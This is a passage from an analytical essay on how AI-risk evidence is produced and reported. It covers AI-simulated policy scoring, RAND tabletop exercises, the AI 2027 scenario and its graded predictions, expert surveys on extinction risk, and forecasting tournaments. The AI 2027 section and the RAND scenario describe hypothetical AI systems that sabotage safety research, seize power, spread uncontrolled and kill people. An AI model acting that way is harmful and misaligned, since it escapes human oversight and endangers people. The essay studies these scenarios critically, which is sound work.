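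For each harm, the researchers used three short stories, written by an AI model and set in the United States about five years ahead. In earlier studies, members of the public had read such stories, rated how severe and widespread the harm was, and suggested who should do what about it. Their suggestions produced 31 measures against political manipulation, 16 against unemployment and 26 against sensationalism. Members of the public also rated how far they agreed with each measure and how urgent it was. The four researchers acted as the expert panel. They rated each measure's cost from 1 to 3 or declared the measure unworkable, and any one of them could veto it.

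The next step was to estimate what a set of measures would achieve. An AI model rewrote each story as though those measures were in force, and another model, which the researchers had adjusted to imitate the public's ratings, judged how much the harm had fallen. Each set then received a score:

score = α × (fall in perceived harm) − β × (cost) + γ × (public support)

The weights α, β and γ represent how much a policymaker cares about each part. Thirty-one measures can form about two billion combinations, so the researchers used a search method that repeatedly recombines the better ones.

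The number of measures chosen depended heavily on the weights. When only harm counted, the search chose 11 measures on average, and severity fell by 1.76 points on a five-point scale. When harm had half the weight, and cost and public support a quarter each, it chose five measures and severity still fell by 1.58 points. With equal weights, it chose only one or two. A policymaker could learn that most of the estimated benefit came from a few measures.

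When the researchers gave cost no weight, 67 per cent of the runs included at least one unworkable measure, such as requiring social media companies to label every AI-generated post. They take this as proof that experts are needed. The study's design partly produced this finding, though, because the program removed unworkable measures whenever cost had any weight, and the researchers had decided which measures were unworkable.

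The estimates of harm are weaker. They measure *perceived* harm, and a model asked to rewrite a story with a policy in force may write one in which the policy works. The public ratings also hid much disagreement. In the earlier data, agreement between individual raters averaged 0.07, where 1 would be perfect. The model matched average severity ratings quite well, with a correlation of 0.79, but when raters disagree this much, their average does not represent any of them very well. Barnett and colleagues present the method as a starting point for deliberation and acknowledge that they had not tried it with policymakers or a representative public.

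### Rehearsing a crisis

In a tabletop exercise, participants take on roles and respond to an unfolding emergency. Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026), in *Looking Beyond the Government’s Regulatory Toolkit*, drew on five such exercises designed by RAND, along with interviews and a literature review. They identified three roles for businesses and civil society: managing technical risks, rewarding safety through markets, and supporting the public through disruption. Insurers and large purchasers, for example, could make safety a condition of doing business. Because the advice combines three kinds of evidence, it is hard to say how much the exercises contributed.

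*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes more fully how RAND runs an exercise. RAND's "Day After" format dates back to studies of nuclear proliferation, according to its *Strategic Information Warfare*. Each session lasts two hours, needs no preparation and has 10 to 16 players. In the version Smith and colleagues describe, the players act as senior members of the US National Security Council, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor.

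In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. An expert briefs the players, who discuss what to recommend to the president. In the second turn, a week later, they learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading around the world. The players revise their advice and look back at their first decisions. Notetakers record the discussion, and RAND analysts compare the notes from different sessions.

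RAND ran this scenario four times in 2025 with 50 players, of whom 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The runs produced a list of questions the players had struggled with, capabilities they wished they had, and plans they thought somebody should write.

The most useful finding was that the players' preferred response depended on whom they suspected of the attack. Those who suspected China wanted to mobilise against it, while those who suspected a rogue AI wanted China's help in locking down networks. The government could hardly do both, so the players wanted a faster way to identify the attacker and a private channel to Beijing. They also looked for steps that would help no matter who was responsible, such as isolating compromised data centres.

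*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional AI model that the players' own government had funded. The officials spent time arguing about whether this was a national crisis, because they had no agreed threshold for declaring one. They also had to rely on the developer's account of the model's risks, and concluded that governments need their own experts to evaluate models.

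These recommendations are sensible, but the scenarios led players towards them. Players who do not know who attacked them will probably ask for better ways to find out, and officials who have only the developer's word will want a second opinion. These findings do poorly on the sensitivity test because almost any group of players would probably have reached them. The conflict over China is more informative because it came from the players' own reasoning. Smith and colleagues suggest giving future players some of the capabilities that earlier ones requested, to see whether they help. That would be an improvement, although RAND would still decide what happens when players use them.

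### A scenario with predictions to grade

*AI 2027* makes a bolder claim than RAND's exercise, which does not ask players to believe that robots will attack Los Angeles. The AI Futures Project published the scenario in April 2025. Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, mainly wrote it. In the scenario, AI systems take over coding at a leading American company in early 2027 and then improve themselves until, about a year later, they far surpass the best humans at every mental task. In one ending, the company keeps racing against China, and AI systems with goals of their own kill almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and its systems turn out to be safe.

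In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says that while writing the story, he and his co-authors tried to find a happy ending that did not depend on making AI safe within two or three months, but could not find one that seemed politically realistic.

The scenario also contains numbers that anyone can check. Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) estimated how fast each quantity had moved compared with the scenario, with 1 meaning on schedule and 0.5 half as fast. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software, the scenario had the best score rising from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but the actual best score was only 74.5. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted.

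They then combined the results by category, which gave totals of 58 to 66 per cent, and summarised progress as roughly 65 per cent of the predicted pace. Weighting each prediction equally would have given a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84 per cent, but they considered this a worse measure. The two methods give different results when some categories contain more predictions than others. If four predictions about computing power are on schedule and the only one about benchmarks is at 0.3 of the predicted pace, the average is 0.65 by category and 0.86 by prediction. In July 2026, a preliminary analysis of newer data raised their own figure to about 75 per cent.

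At 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, its 2027 takeoff would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. In the scenario, the takeoff begins about 21 months after publication and ends after about 33, and dividing both by 0.65 gives about 32 and 51 months. Lifland and Kokotajlo put it later still, between mid-2028 and mid-2030, because they expected growth in computing power and staff to slow.

The score covers only 2025, before AI systems in the story sabotage safety research or seize power, so it is evidence about speed but hardly any evidence about misalignment. The authors judged their descriptive predictions separately and found most of them on schedule, such as the prediction that companies would advertise AI agents as personal assistants but struggle to get people to use them. They were assessing their own work, and even the numerical comparisons involved judgement. For example, one measure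 of the length of coding tasks that AI can handle moved at 1.04 times the pace of a central projection from their model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of their published graph, which contained an error.

### The forecasts of November 2026

The forecasts have since changed several times. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, reported only slightly shorter timelines.

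The change on 10 November was much larger. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

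Their main evidence was a report on Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that the combined test scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Eighty per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI's help alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast, the figure Lifland and colleagues use. They calculate that this puts AI's contribution five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

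The new figure does not contradict the earlier score. That score averaged many quantities over 2025, while the new figure describes one kind of progress at one company in late 2026. But it surprised the authors, because less than three months before, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such an acceleration by November at under 4 per cent. They were right to revise their views after so large a miss, but the revision depends heavily on a single report. The 80 per cent in that report is an explicit guess, and METR removed from the public version its evidence that growth in computing power could not explain the acceleration.

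How much this uncertainty matters depends on what people use the scenario for. A company that read *AI 2027* and improved its defences against the theft of its models has lost little if the danger comes in 2029. But the authors now call for an urgent pause or substantial slowdown in frontier AI development, and a government deciding whether to impose one needs to know how likely the scenario is and how soon it might happen.

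### Whether a vivid story persuades too much

Lifland said on AXRP that a scenario feels "more pressing or real" than an abstract argument. That helps to hold readers' attention, but it can distort their judgement, because each added detail makes a story easier to picture and less likely to come true. If a story needs five events in a row, and each has a 70 per cent chance once the previous ones have happened, the whole story has a 17 per cent chance. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported this distortion among professional forecasters. One group gave a higher probability to a Soviet invasion of Poland together with a break in relations between Washington and Moscow than another group gave to the break alone.

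Scott Alexander, a well-known blogger, rewrote several drafts of *AI 2027* to make them more engaging. The rewriting did not make any event in the story more likely, but Lifland thinks it probably contributed a great deal to the scenario's success.

Lifland argues in defence that a vague forecast is safer but less useful, and that any real future will contain many details that looked unlikely beforehand. Choosing the most likely event at every step would not solve the problem either, because the resulting story would contain too few extraordinary events. If each month has a 3 per cent chance of such an event, the best guess for any single month is that none happens, but the chance of at least one in two years is 52 per cent.

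Writing out a scenario in detail can also expose weak ideas. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* gives the example of someone who calls for "democratic, multinational development" of artificial general intelligence. When asked to write out how this would happen, the person may find that they approve of democracy but have no plan. The exercise might also reveal that retraining schemes, which helped workers through earlier waves of automation, would do little if AI could also do the new jobs.

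Defenders can also point to a track record. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls Kokotajlo's scenario from about four years earlier a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of what followed. That is some evidence of skill, but many people write about the future, and readers mostly remember the ones who turned out to be right.

These replies give people a good reason to write detailed scenarios and to argue with those who do. They are less useful for preventing someone who only reads the finished story from overestimating its likelihood. Printing a probability beside each important turn in the story would help. In conversation, Lifland puts the chance of AI systems having the particular goals described in the story at perhaps 10 or 20 per cent. Giving people several equally vivid futures would also help. RAND has run 52 sessions using nine different scenarios, but an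 official who plays only the one about rogue AI may think it much more likely than the other eight.

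## The view that process mainly supplies rhetoric

RAND chooses which of its nine scenarios an official plays, so it partly chooses which danger the official will worry about afterwards. Sceptics think that organisers' choices largely determine what surveys, panels and assemblies conclude. An organisation that already knows what it wants to say can arrange a process that is likely to produce that conclusion, then cite the process instead of defending the claim. It can do this without cheating, because honest organisers have to make the same choices, and people who hear only the result cannot see them.

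### Participation without power

Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US government on involving citizens in its urban programmes, made the best-known version of this complaint in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969). She ranked eight kinds of participation by how much power they gave residents. On the bottom two rungs (manipulation and therapy), officials try to win residents over or cure them of their supposed failings. On the next three (informing, consultation and placation), residents may hear the plans, give opinions or sit on a committee, but officials still decide. Residents can bargain with officials or overrule them only on the top three rungs (partnership, delegated power and citizen control). *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) describes the ladder as a measure of how far a process redistributes power to citizens.

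By that measure, a citizens' assembly whose advice a minister can ignore belongs in the middle of the ladder, even if its briefing was balanced. The ladder does not measure whether an estimate of catastrophe is accurate.

Mona Sloane and her co-authors brought the complaint to AI in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), which warns against "participation-washing". They distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. People participate as workers when their labour or data goes into a system, sometimes without their consent or pay. A one-off focus group is consultation. Participation as justice requires a lasting relationship in which affected people help decide whether and how to build a system. A developer could truthfully call any of these "public participation", though most listeners would probably imagine something close to the third.

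Participation can also improve a product without giving the participants any power. According to *Power to the People?* (2022), large American companies adopted participatory design in the 1970s and 1980s to make better office technology at lower cost. Consumers gained, but the process did not have to benefit the participants. *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships* (2024) relays a warning that companies may confuse inclusion with participation. A company that adds more dialects to its training data, for example, includes more people without letting them decide anything.

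### Why distrusted institutions use numbers

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argued that institutions turn to strict quantitative rules mainly when outsiders distrust them. Officials without an electoral mandate are open to charges of bias, and a calculation lets them make a decision without appearing to have made it themselves.

One of Porter's main cases is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and harbours. The Corps developed elaborate rules for comparing costs with benefits, and Porter traces them largely to attacks from railways, electricity companies and rival agencies. Actuaries in Victorian Britain were trusted more. When Parliament considered imposing uniform calculations on insurers, the actuaries resisted, insisting that no formula could replace their judgement.

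If Porter is right, an institution uses precise numbers because it needs to defend itself, and not necessarily because it knows much. This fits AI risk fairly well. A small research group that warns of human extinction will meet suspicion, and "738 researchers" sounds more impersonal than "we think". Porter's account explains why people produce numbers, but a number produced in self-defence can still be correct. Rules also constrain the people who adopt them. Once the Corps had published a method, its opponents could check whether a favoured dam passed.

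### How a process can return the organiser's own view

Organisers of surveys, panels and assemblies can influence the result at every stage from the question to the summary, and small influences can add up. Suppose that 42 per cent of the public would support the release of a powerful AI model after a neutral process. The organiser mentions medical benefits in the question, recruits partly from the developer's customers, and lets the developer's engineers give the main talk. If each choice adds four points, support reaches 54 per cent. Without anyone lying, the organiser can then report that a majority of the public approves, although the organiser's choices produced that majority.

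An organiser can also run several processes and cite only one. If each has a 20 per cent chance of producing the desired answer by luck, at least one of five will do so 67 per cent of the time.

The summary probably matters most, because few people read anything else. People who repeat it can also change it further, without the organiser's involvement.

### How "half of AI researchers" came about

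AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) became one of the most quoted pieces of evidence about AI risk. The research group wrote to about 4,271 people who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences in 2021, and 738 (17 per cent) replied, some answering only part of the survey.

Respondents had to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They divided 100 percentage points among five long-run outcomes for humanity, the worst of which was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for that outcome was 5 per cent and the mean 14 per cent. Forty-eight per cent of respondents gave it at least 10 per cent, while a quarter gave it zero. A writer could accurately quote any of these figures and, by choosing among them, make the field sound either alarmed or fairly relaxed.

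"Extremely bad" might include lesser disasters, so AI Impacts also asked some respondents about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 149 people who estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause this gave a median of 5 per cent. Another 162 estimated the chance that human inability to control advanced AI would cause it, and their median was 10 per cent. Losing control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so the second probability cannot be higher than the first. AI Impacts suggested that the gap might be noise, since different people answered each question, or that the more specific story seemed more plausible.

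In March 2023 the historian Yuval Noah Harari and two founders of the Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group, cited the survey in the New York Times. Stuff's *Hold your AI horses experts warn* (2023) reports their claim that half of those surveyed saw at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction or similar disempowerment "from future AI systems". They gave the number of researchers as about 700, which was the number who had answered some part of the survey. Their description combined parts of different questions. The phrase about future AI systems resembles the question that 149 people answered, but at least half of them gave 5 per cent or less. The claim that half gave 10 per cent or more fits the question about losing control, which 162 people answered.

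Tristan Harris, one of the two founders, mentioned the loss of control when he repeated the claim in a talk, but he gave extinction as the only outcome and attributed the view to "50 percent of AI researchers". BroBible's *Half Of Artificial Intelligence Researchers Believe AI Could Cause Humans To Go Extinct* then dropped the probability from its headline. A researcher who puts the chance at one in a million also believes that AI could cause extinction, so readers can't tell from the headline how worried the researchers were.

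AI Impacts assigned the extinction questions at random, so the small number of people who answered them makes the results less precise but does not bias them. This weakens the objection, made by some critics of the claim, that so few people answered. With 162 answers, a result of 50 per cent has a margin of error of about eight points either way. The 48 per cent figure for "extremely bad" outcomes came from 559 people, and AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* summarised it fairly as nearly half of people being "at ten percent or more". The public claim was therefore roughly right about how many respondents saw a substantial risk, but imprecise about which question they had answered.

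AI Impacts repeated the survey in October 2023 with 2,778 researchers from six conferences and journals. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues reported that the share who gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome had fallen from 48 per cent in 2022 to 38 per cent. On three questions that explicitly mentioned extinction or disempowerment, the share ranged from 41 to 51 per cent. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of the 2025 campaigning book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes the outcome's wording accurately but still cites the 2022 figure.

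The new results also changed as they spread. The paper's abstract says that between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave "at least" a 10 per cent chance to such outcomes, but a passage in the body says "greater than". The second wording cannot be right for the question that produced the 51 per cent figure, because the median answer to that question was 10 per cent. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* repeated "greater than" and also called the 5 per cent median a mean. Semafor's headline, *Researchers think there's a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity*, left out disempowerment.

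The last omission matters most. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, acknowledges in *FAQ* (2025) that nobody knows how much of their probability respondents meant for literal extinction. She cites some evidence that extinction was a small part, and accepts that "risk of extinction" can be misleading shorthand.

### What changes when the question changes

Rewording had a much larger effect on dates. In the 2023 survey, some people estimated when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and others estimated the same for every *occupation*. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average reached a 50 per cent chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. These dates are 69 years apart, though they should be close because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks.

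Grace and colleagues do not know why. The question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations followed others about truck drivers, surgeons and other workers, and a request to think of one of the last occupations that machines would take over. Thinking about that occupation may have reminded people of obstacles. Answers also varied with the format of the question. When people named the year in which tasks would reach a 50 per cent chance, their answers averaged 17 years away, but when they gave probabilities for fixed years, the equivalent figure was 34 years.

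The survey therefore does badly on the sensitivity test as a guide to when AI will surpass people. It does better as a guide to whether researchers see a serious risk, since the median stayed at 5 or 10 per cent across four questions about extremely bad outcomes. However, all four asked for a percentage. In a 2023 study, Karger and colleagues showed one group examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, then asked them to estimate the chance of human extinction as "1 in X". The median was about 750,000 times lower than when people gave a percentage. Grace replies that nobody has replicated the result, and that someone who believed the chance was one in a million would enter 0 or 1 per cent, not 5. These doubts are reasonable, but AI Impacts could test the effect by giving the "1 in X" version to a random subset of its next sample.

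The choice of participants seems to have mattered less than critics suspect. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that expert surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential, while other critics suspect that they attract people worried about extinction. AI Impacts offered payment and did not mention risk in its invitation. The median risk estimate was also 5 per cent among respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines, so a surplus of people already worried about extinction cannot explain that figure.

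In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) reject asking researchers for probabilities, arguing that it treats them as having privileged access to the future and hides the diversity of their views. In summer 2024 they invited 99,516 authors of AI papers to take a different survey and analysed 4,260 responses. Only about 3 per cent of the answers to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" were about existential risk. In their own summary, RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team answers the title question with "Our survey suggests not".

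That conclusion doesn't follow either. A homeowner may worry most about burglary and still insure the house against fire. Similarly, a researcher could give extinction a 10 per cent chance and name misinformation as her greatest worry, perhaps because it is already happening.

The result also depended on how the team sorted the answers. The team used 51 categories, and even the most common, malicious use, accounted for only 10.6 per cent. Alignment and control, advanced AI, general safety and disempowerment had their own categories, separate from existential risk. Merging these four with existential risk would have given up to 12 per cent. Merging malicious use with other misuse would have given up to 20.5 per cent, so existential risk would still not have come first. But the 3 per cent figure makes it look more marginal than it was.

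Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who regretted answering AI Impacts' questions because they did not specify how AI would cause extinction. Grace replied that at least one survey should find out whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. She has since run another wave of the survey, in 2024, and described its results as "coming soon" on 31 October 2025, when the newest published figures were two years old.

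### A share that became a probability

The Forecasting Research Institute set up its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel partly to replace vague predictions with forecasts it could score. More than 300 experts take part, along with superforecasters and members of the public. One of the panel's first surveys described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and outcompetes any human software engineer.

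People in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, so the institute asked experts to predict what percentage of panellists would then choose each scenario as the best match. For rapid progress, their average answer was 23 per cent. In November 2025 the institute reported this predicted share as a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress.

A share of panellists is not a probability. Suppose an expert named Nina thinks rapid progress has a 20 per cent chance. If it happens, she expects 80 per cent of panellists to choose "rapid", and if it does not, she expects 10 per cent to choose it anyway. The share she should expect is

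0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 10% = 24%

Another expert, Omar, puts the chance of rapid progress at zero but thinks 24 per cent of panellists will be impressed enough to say it was rapid, so he gives the same answer as Nina. An expert who shared Nina's view of the panel but put the chance of rapid progress at 90 per cent would answer 73 per cent. When experts have expectations like Nina's, the question moves confident answers towards the middle, so readers can infer little from the average about how probable the experts thought the scenario was.

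A reader raised the problem on an online forum that month, and a second reader set out the mathematics. By 2 December the institute had corrected the report and its announcement to say that the average expert expects 23 per cent of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The correction describes the question accurately, but it cannot show how respondents understood it. One admitted answering as though it asked for a probability, and others may have done the same.

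Karger replied that the report had five main findings, each supported by several pieces of evidence, and that the mistake did not greatly affect them. This is fair to the report as a whole, which covered 18 questions. But the announcement featured the 23 per cent figure, and many people would have been more interested in it than in forecasts of electricity use.

A later survey of the same panel led to a dispute about a missing caveat. In February 2026 the institute published a summary that called superforecasters "the most bullish group" on when AI would beat its forecasting benchmark. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects that the summary left out the full report's explanation of why many forecasters thought an early win for AI might mean little. The objection has some merit, although the summary did say that the significance of the achievement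 "is debated". Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a commercial reason to want the caveat in full.

### Whether outsiders accept the result

If process mainly supplies rhetoric, telling people that a citizens' assembly made a decision should make them more willing to accept it, whether or not the assembly did its job well. Experiments partly support this prediction.

*Can the use of minipublics backfire?* (2023), by Lisa van Dijk and Jonas Lefevere, tested how people who had not taken part in a mini-public reacted to its use. The online experiment, with about 3,100 people in Belgium, compared decisions that involved a mini-public with decisions by elected representatives alone. The mini-public tended to raise support for the political system when the government fully adopted its recommendations. When the government did not adopt them, support was lower than if there had been no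 mini-public. Outsiders were therefore responding to what the government did with the recommendations, as well as to the use of a mini-public. A government that holds an assembly for show risks losing support if people notice.

In *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (2019), Peter Esaiasson and colleagues drew on a large number of experiments and found that fair procedures made people more willing to accept a decision, but that whether they liked the outcome had a far stronger effect. Their work covers decision procedures in general, so it is only indirect evidence about assemblies. It does suggest that a government should not expect an assembly to get many opponents of a policy to accept it.

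Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, studied people on the losing side of decisions. Their 181 participants, recruited online, considered proposals about work, such as a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour. An AI system interviewed some participants for about 45 minutes about their lives and opinions. Some also used an interactive display that showed where interviewees probably stood on each proposal and played recordings of them describing their experiences. All participants faced decisions that went against their stated preferences. Those who used the display saw the decisions as more legitimate and trusted the process more.

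A sceptic could say that a better display made people more content to lose. That is possible, since the experiment measured perceived legitimacy and not the quality of the decisions. But participants also heard why others disagreed with them, and understanding an opponent's reasons can be a sound basis for accepting defeat. The study cannot separate these explanations. Its result also may not carry over to people who only read about an assembly in the news, because it tested people who had taken part in some way, and Fulay and colleagues did not use a mini-public.

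### What published methods make possible

Defenders of these processes can point out that nearly all the errors above came to light because the organisers published their methods, whereas a chief executive who announces a 10 per cent chance of disaster gives readers nothing comparable to check. AI Impacts released its data and exact wordings, so anyone can see which question "half of AI researchers" answered. The panel's report included the question that contradicted its own summary, and the institute corrected the error within weeks of the first objection. O'Donovan and colleagues listed all their categories, which lets readers add them up differently.

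This is a good reply to the claim that process adds only rhetoric. Porter's account even supports it, because the rules a distrusted institution adopts to protect itself also give its critics something to use against it. Grace adds that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people about AI are often better than those of whoever is in charge. Her surveys also refuted the common assumption that nobody who works on AI is worried about existential risk. That conclusion needs only a rough result, so most of the problems with wording don't undermine it.

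However, publishing the methods gives a conclusion more warrant only for people who read them or can rely on someone else having done so. The people who wrote the report missed the panel's mistake, and two readers had to spend their own time explaining it. Corrections also tend to reach fewer people than the original claim. AI Impacts had published the exact wording seven months before the New York Times article, but this did not prevent the error.

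### Evidence that would tell rhetoric from warrant

A fairly easy experiment could settle the dispute between the two surveys of researchers. One team could draw a single sample, split it randomly in half, and give each half the questions from one survey. If about half of one group again gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10 per cent chance, while 3 per cent of the other named existential risk as their main worry, the contrast would come from the questions rather than from who replied. Nobody could then fairly present either result as what AI researchers think without stating the question.

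The organiser of an assembly or a panel could say in advance which results would change its plans, and publish every process it runs. Readers could then compare how it handled welcome and unwelcome advice. Suppose a government receives 40 recommendations, half of which match what it already intended. It adopts 18 of those 20 and one of the others. It can truthfully announce that it accepted nearly half, but the process changed at most one decision.

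Researchers could also measure rhetorical authority directly by giving people the same conclusion with different accounts of where it came from. One group would see only the conclusion, and a second would also learn that it came from a large panel of experts. A third would read an accurate description of a well-run panel, and a fourth would read about a panel with a slanted briefing and hand-picked members. If the last two groups trusted the conclusion equally, and both trusted it more than the first, that would suggest that mentioning a panel persuades people regardless of the panel's quality. If the fourth group trusted it less than the third, people would be responding to the method, at least when it is described to them. Comparing the second group with the others would show how much credit people give a panel when they know only that it was large and expert, which is usually all they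 learn from a headline.

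## How accurate the forecasts have been

The accuracy of a panel's earlier predictions is the most direct evidence for whether to believe its next one, but headlines about the panel rarely mention it. Since 2022, several groups have made forecasts about AI with specific dates, and some of these can now be scored.

### Four months of argument

The 2022 tournament that Hadshar describes, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, had 169 participants, including specialists and superforecasters. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains that the organisers encouraged them to forecast accurately and to write reasons that would improve other people's forecasts. After four stages of discussion, the two groups had converged very little. The experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was about 3 per cent, while the superforecasters'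 was 0.38 per cent. The Forecasting Research Institute introduced the results in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

If each group had trusted the other's judgement as much as its own, both should have moved towards about 1 per cent, roughly three times the lower figure and a third of the higher one. Either each group thought the other's judgement was worse than its own, or the arguments they exchanged had little to do with why they held their views. In both cases, the choice of participants mattered more than the four months of discussion. An official who consulted only the specialists would have received an estimate eight times as high as one who consulted only the superforecasters.

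A follow-up project brought together 22 people who disagreed even more. According to Hadshar, the concerned participants, all of them specialists, put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent. The two sides worked together to find questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds, but Karger later explained that the answer to even the best question would close only a small part of the gap.

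### What the first 38 answers showed

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute scored the forecasts. Both groups had underestimated AI. The table shows the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome on four tests. MATH contains competition math problems, MMLU has multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, and QuALITY has questions about long passages of text.

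| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better than the superforecasters, though on average they still gave only a one-in-four chance to what happened. The same advances in language models raised all four scores, so the results are closer to one piece of evidence than four. A single result from the table favours the experts' view of AI progress by only about 2 to 1 or 4 to 1. If the four results were independent, the chance of all four would be about 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters' probabilities and about 1 in 500 on the experts', which would favour the experts' view by roughly 65 to 1.

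The experts' advantage disappeared over the full set of questions, which also covered nuclear weapons, bioweapons and climate technology. Experts had expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts had also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Specialists may tend to expect rapid progress in their own field, which would have made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

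The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed in overall accuracy by only 0.18 standard deviations, a gap that chance could explain. A comparison group of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts.

On these questions, individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing will change and the other that the current trend will continue. The group medians may have beaten the no-change rule, though the evidence is weak, and they did not beat the trend rule. The institute points out that many of the questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Both rules do well in quiet periods but cannot predict something unprecedented, such as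 AI's first gold medal or a catastrophe. Still, a panel that asks people to trust its judgement over a trend line should be able to show that its judgement is better.

### Accuracy and beliefs about extinction

Forecasters' short-run accuracy had no statistically significant correlation with their estimates of any of the long-run risks, and the accurate forecasters did not lean towards either 3 per cent or 0.38 per cent. This finding matters more for claims about AI safety than any single accuracy score.

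The scores may be too noisy to reveal a real correlation between forecasting skill and low estimates of risk. Suppose that correlation is 0.3, but only a quarter of the variation in scores comes from skill and the rest from luck. The correlation between scores and estimates would then be 0.3 × √0.25, or 0.15. In a sample of 169 people, chance alone produces a correlation at least that far from zero about one time in 20, so the institute could easily have missed a real relationship. More resolved questions would reduce this problem, provided they were not all about the same few trends.

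The results on the AI questions are not enough to support the experts' higher estimate. The experts expected both faster progress and more danger, but rapid progress is only one part of the argument for extinction. A superforecaster could, for example, have reached 0.38 per cent by giving a 50 per cent chance that sufficiently powerful AI would arrive this century, and a 0.76 per cent chance that it would then cause extinction. If she became certain after seeing the benchmark results that such AI would arrive, her estimate would only double to 0.76 per cent, about a quarter of the experts' figure. Her view of progress could explain the whole gap only if she had originally given such AI less than about a 13 per cent chance of arriving. Otherwise, she and the experts must also disagree about what powerful AI would do once it existed, which none of the tournament's test scores measured.

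The next set of answers is due in 2030. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and experts 9 per cent. A "yes" would make the superforecasters' forecast very inaccurate, although the answer depends on one man's opinion.

### Asking the same people every month

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the source of the misreported 23 per cent figure, should eventually provide a much longer record. The institute launched it in June 2025 and surveys its members every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) lists 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. The institute chose prominent people whom policymakers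 would be likely to consult, so the panel is a reasonable test of the advice governments might receive, but it does not represent everyone who works on AI.

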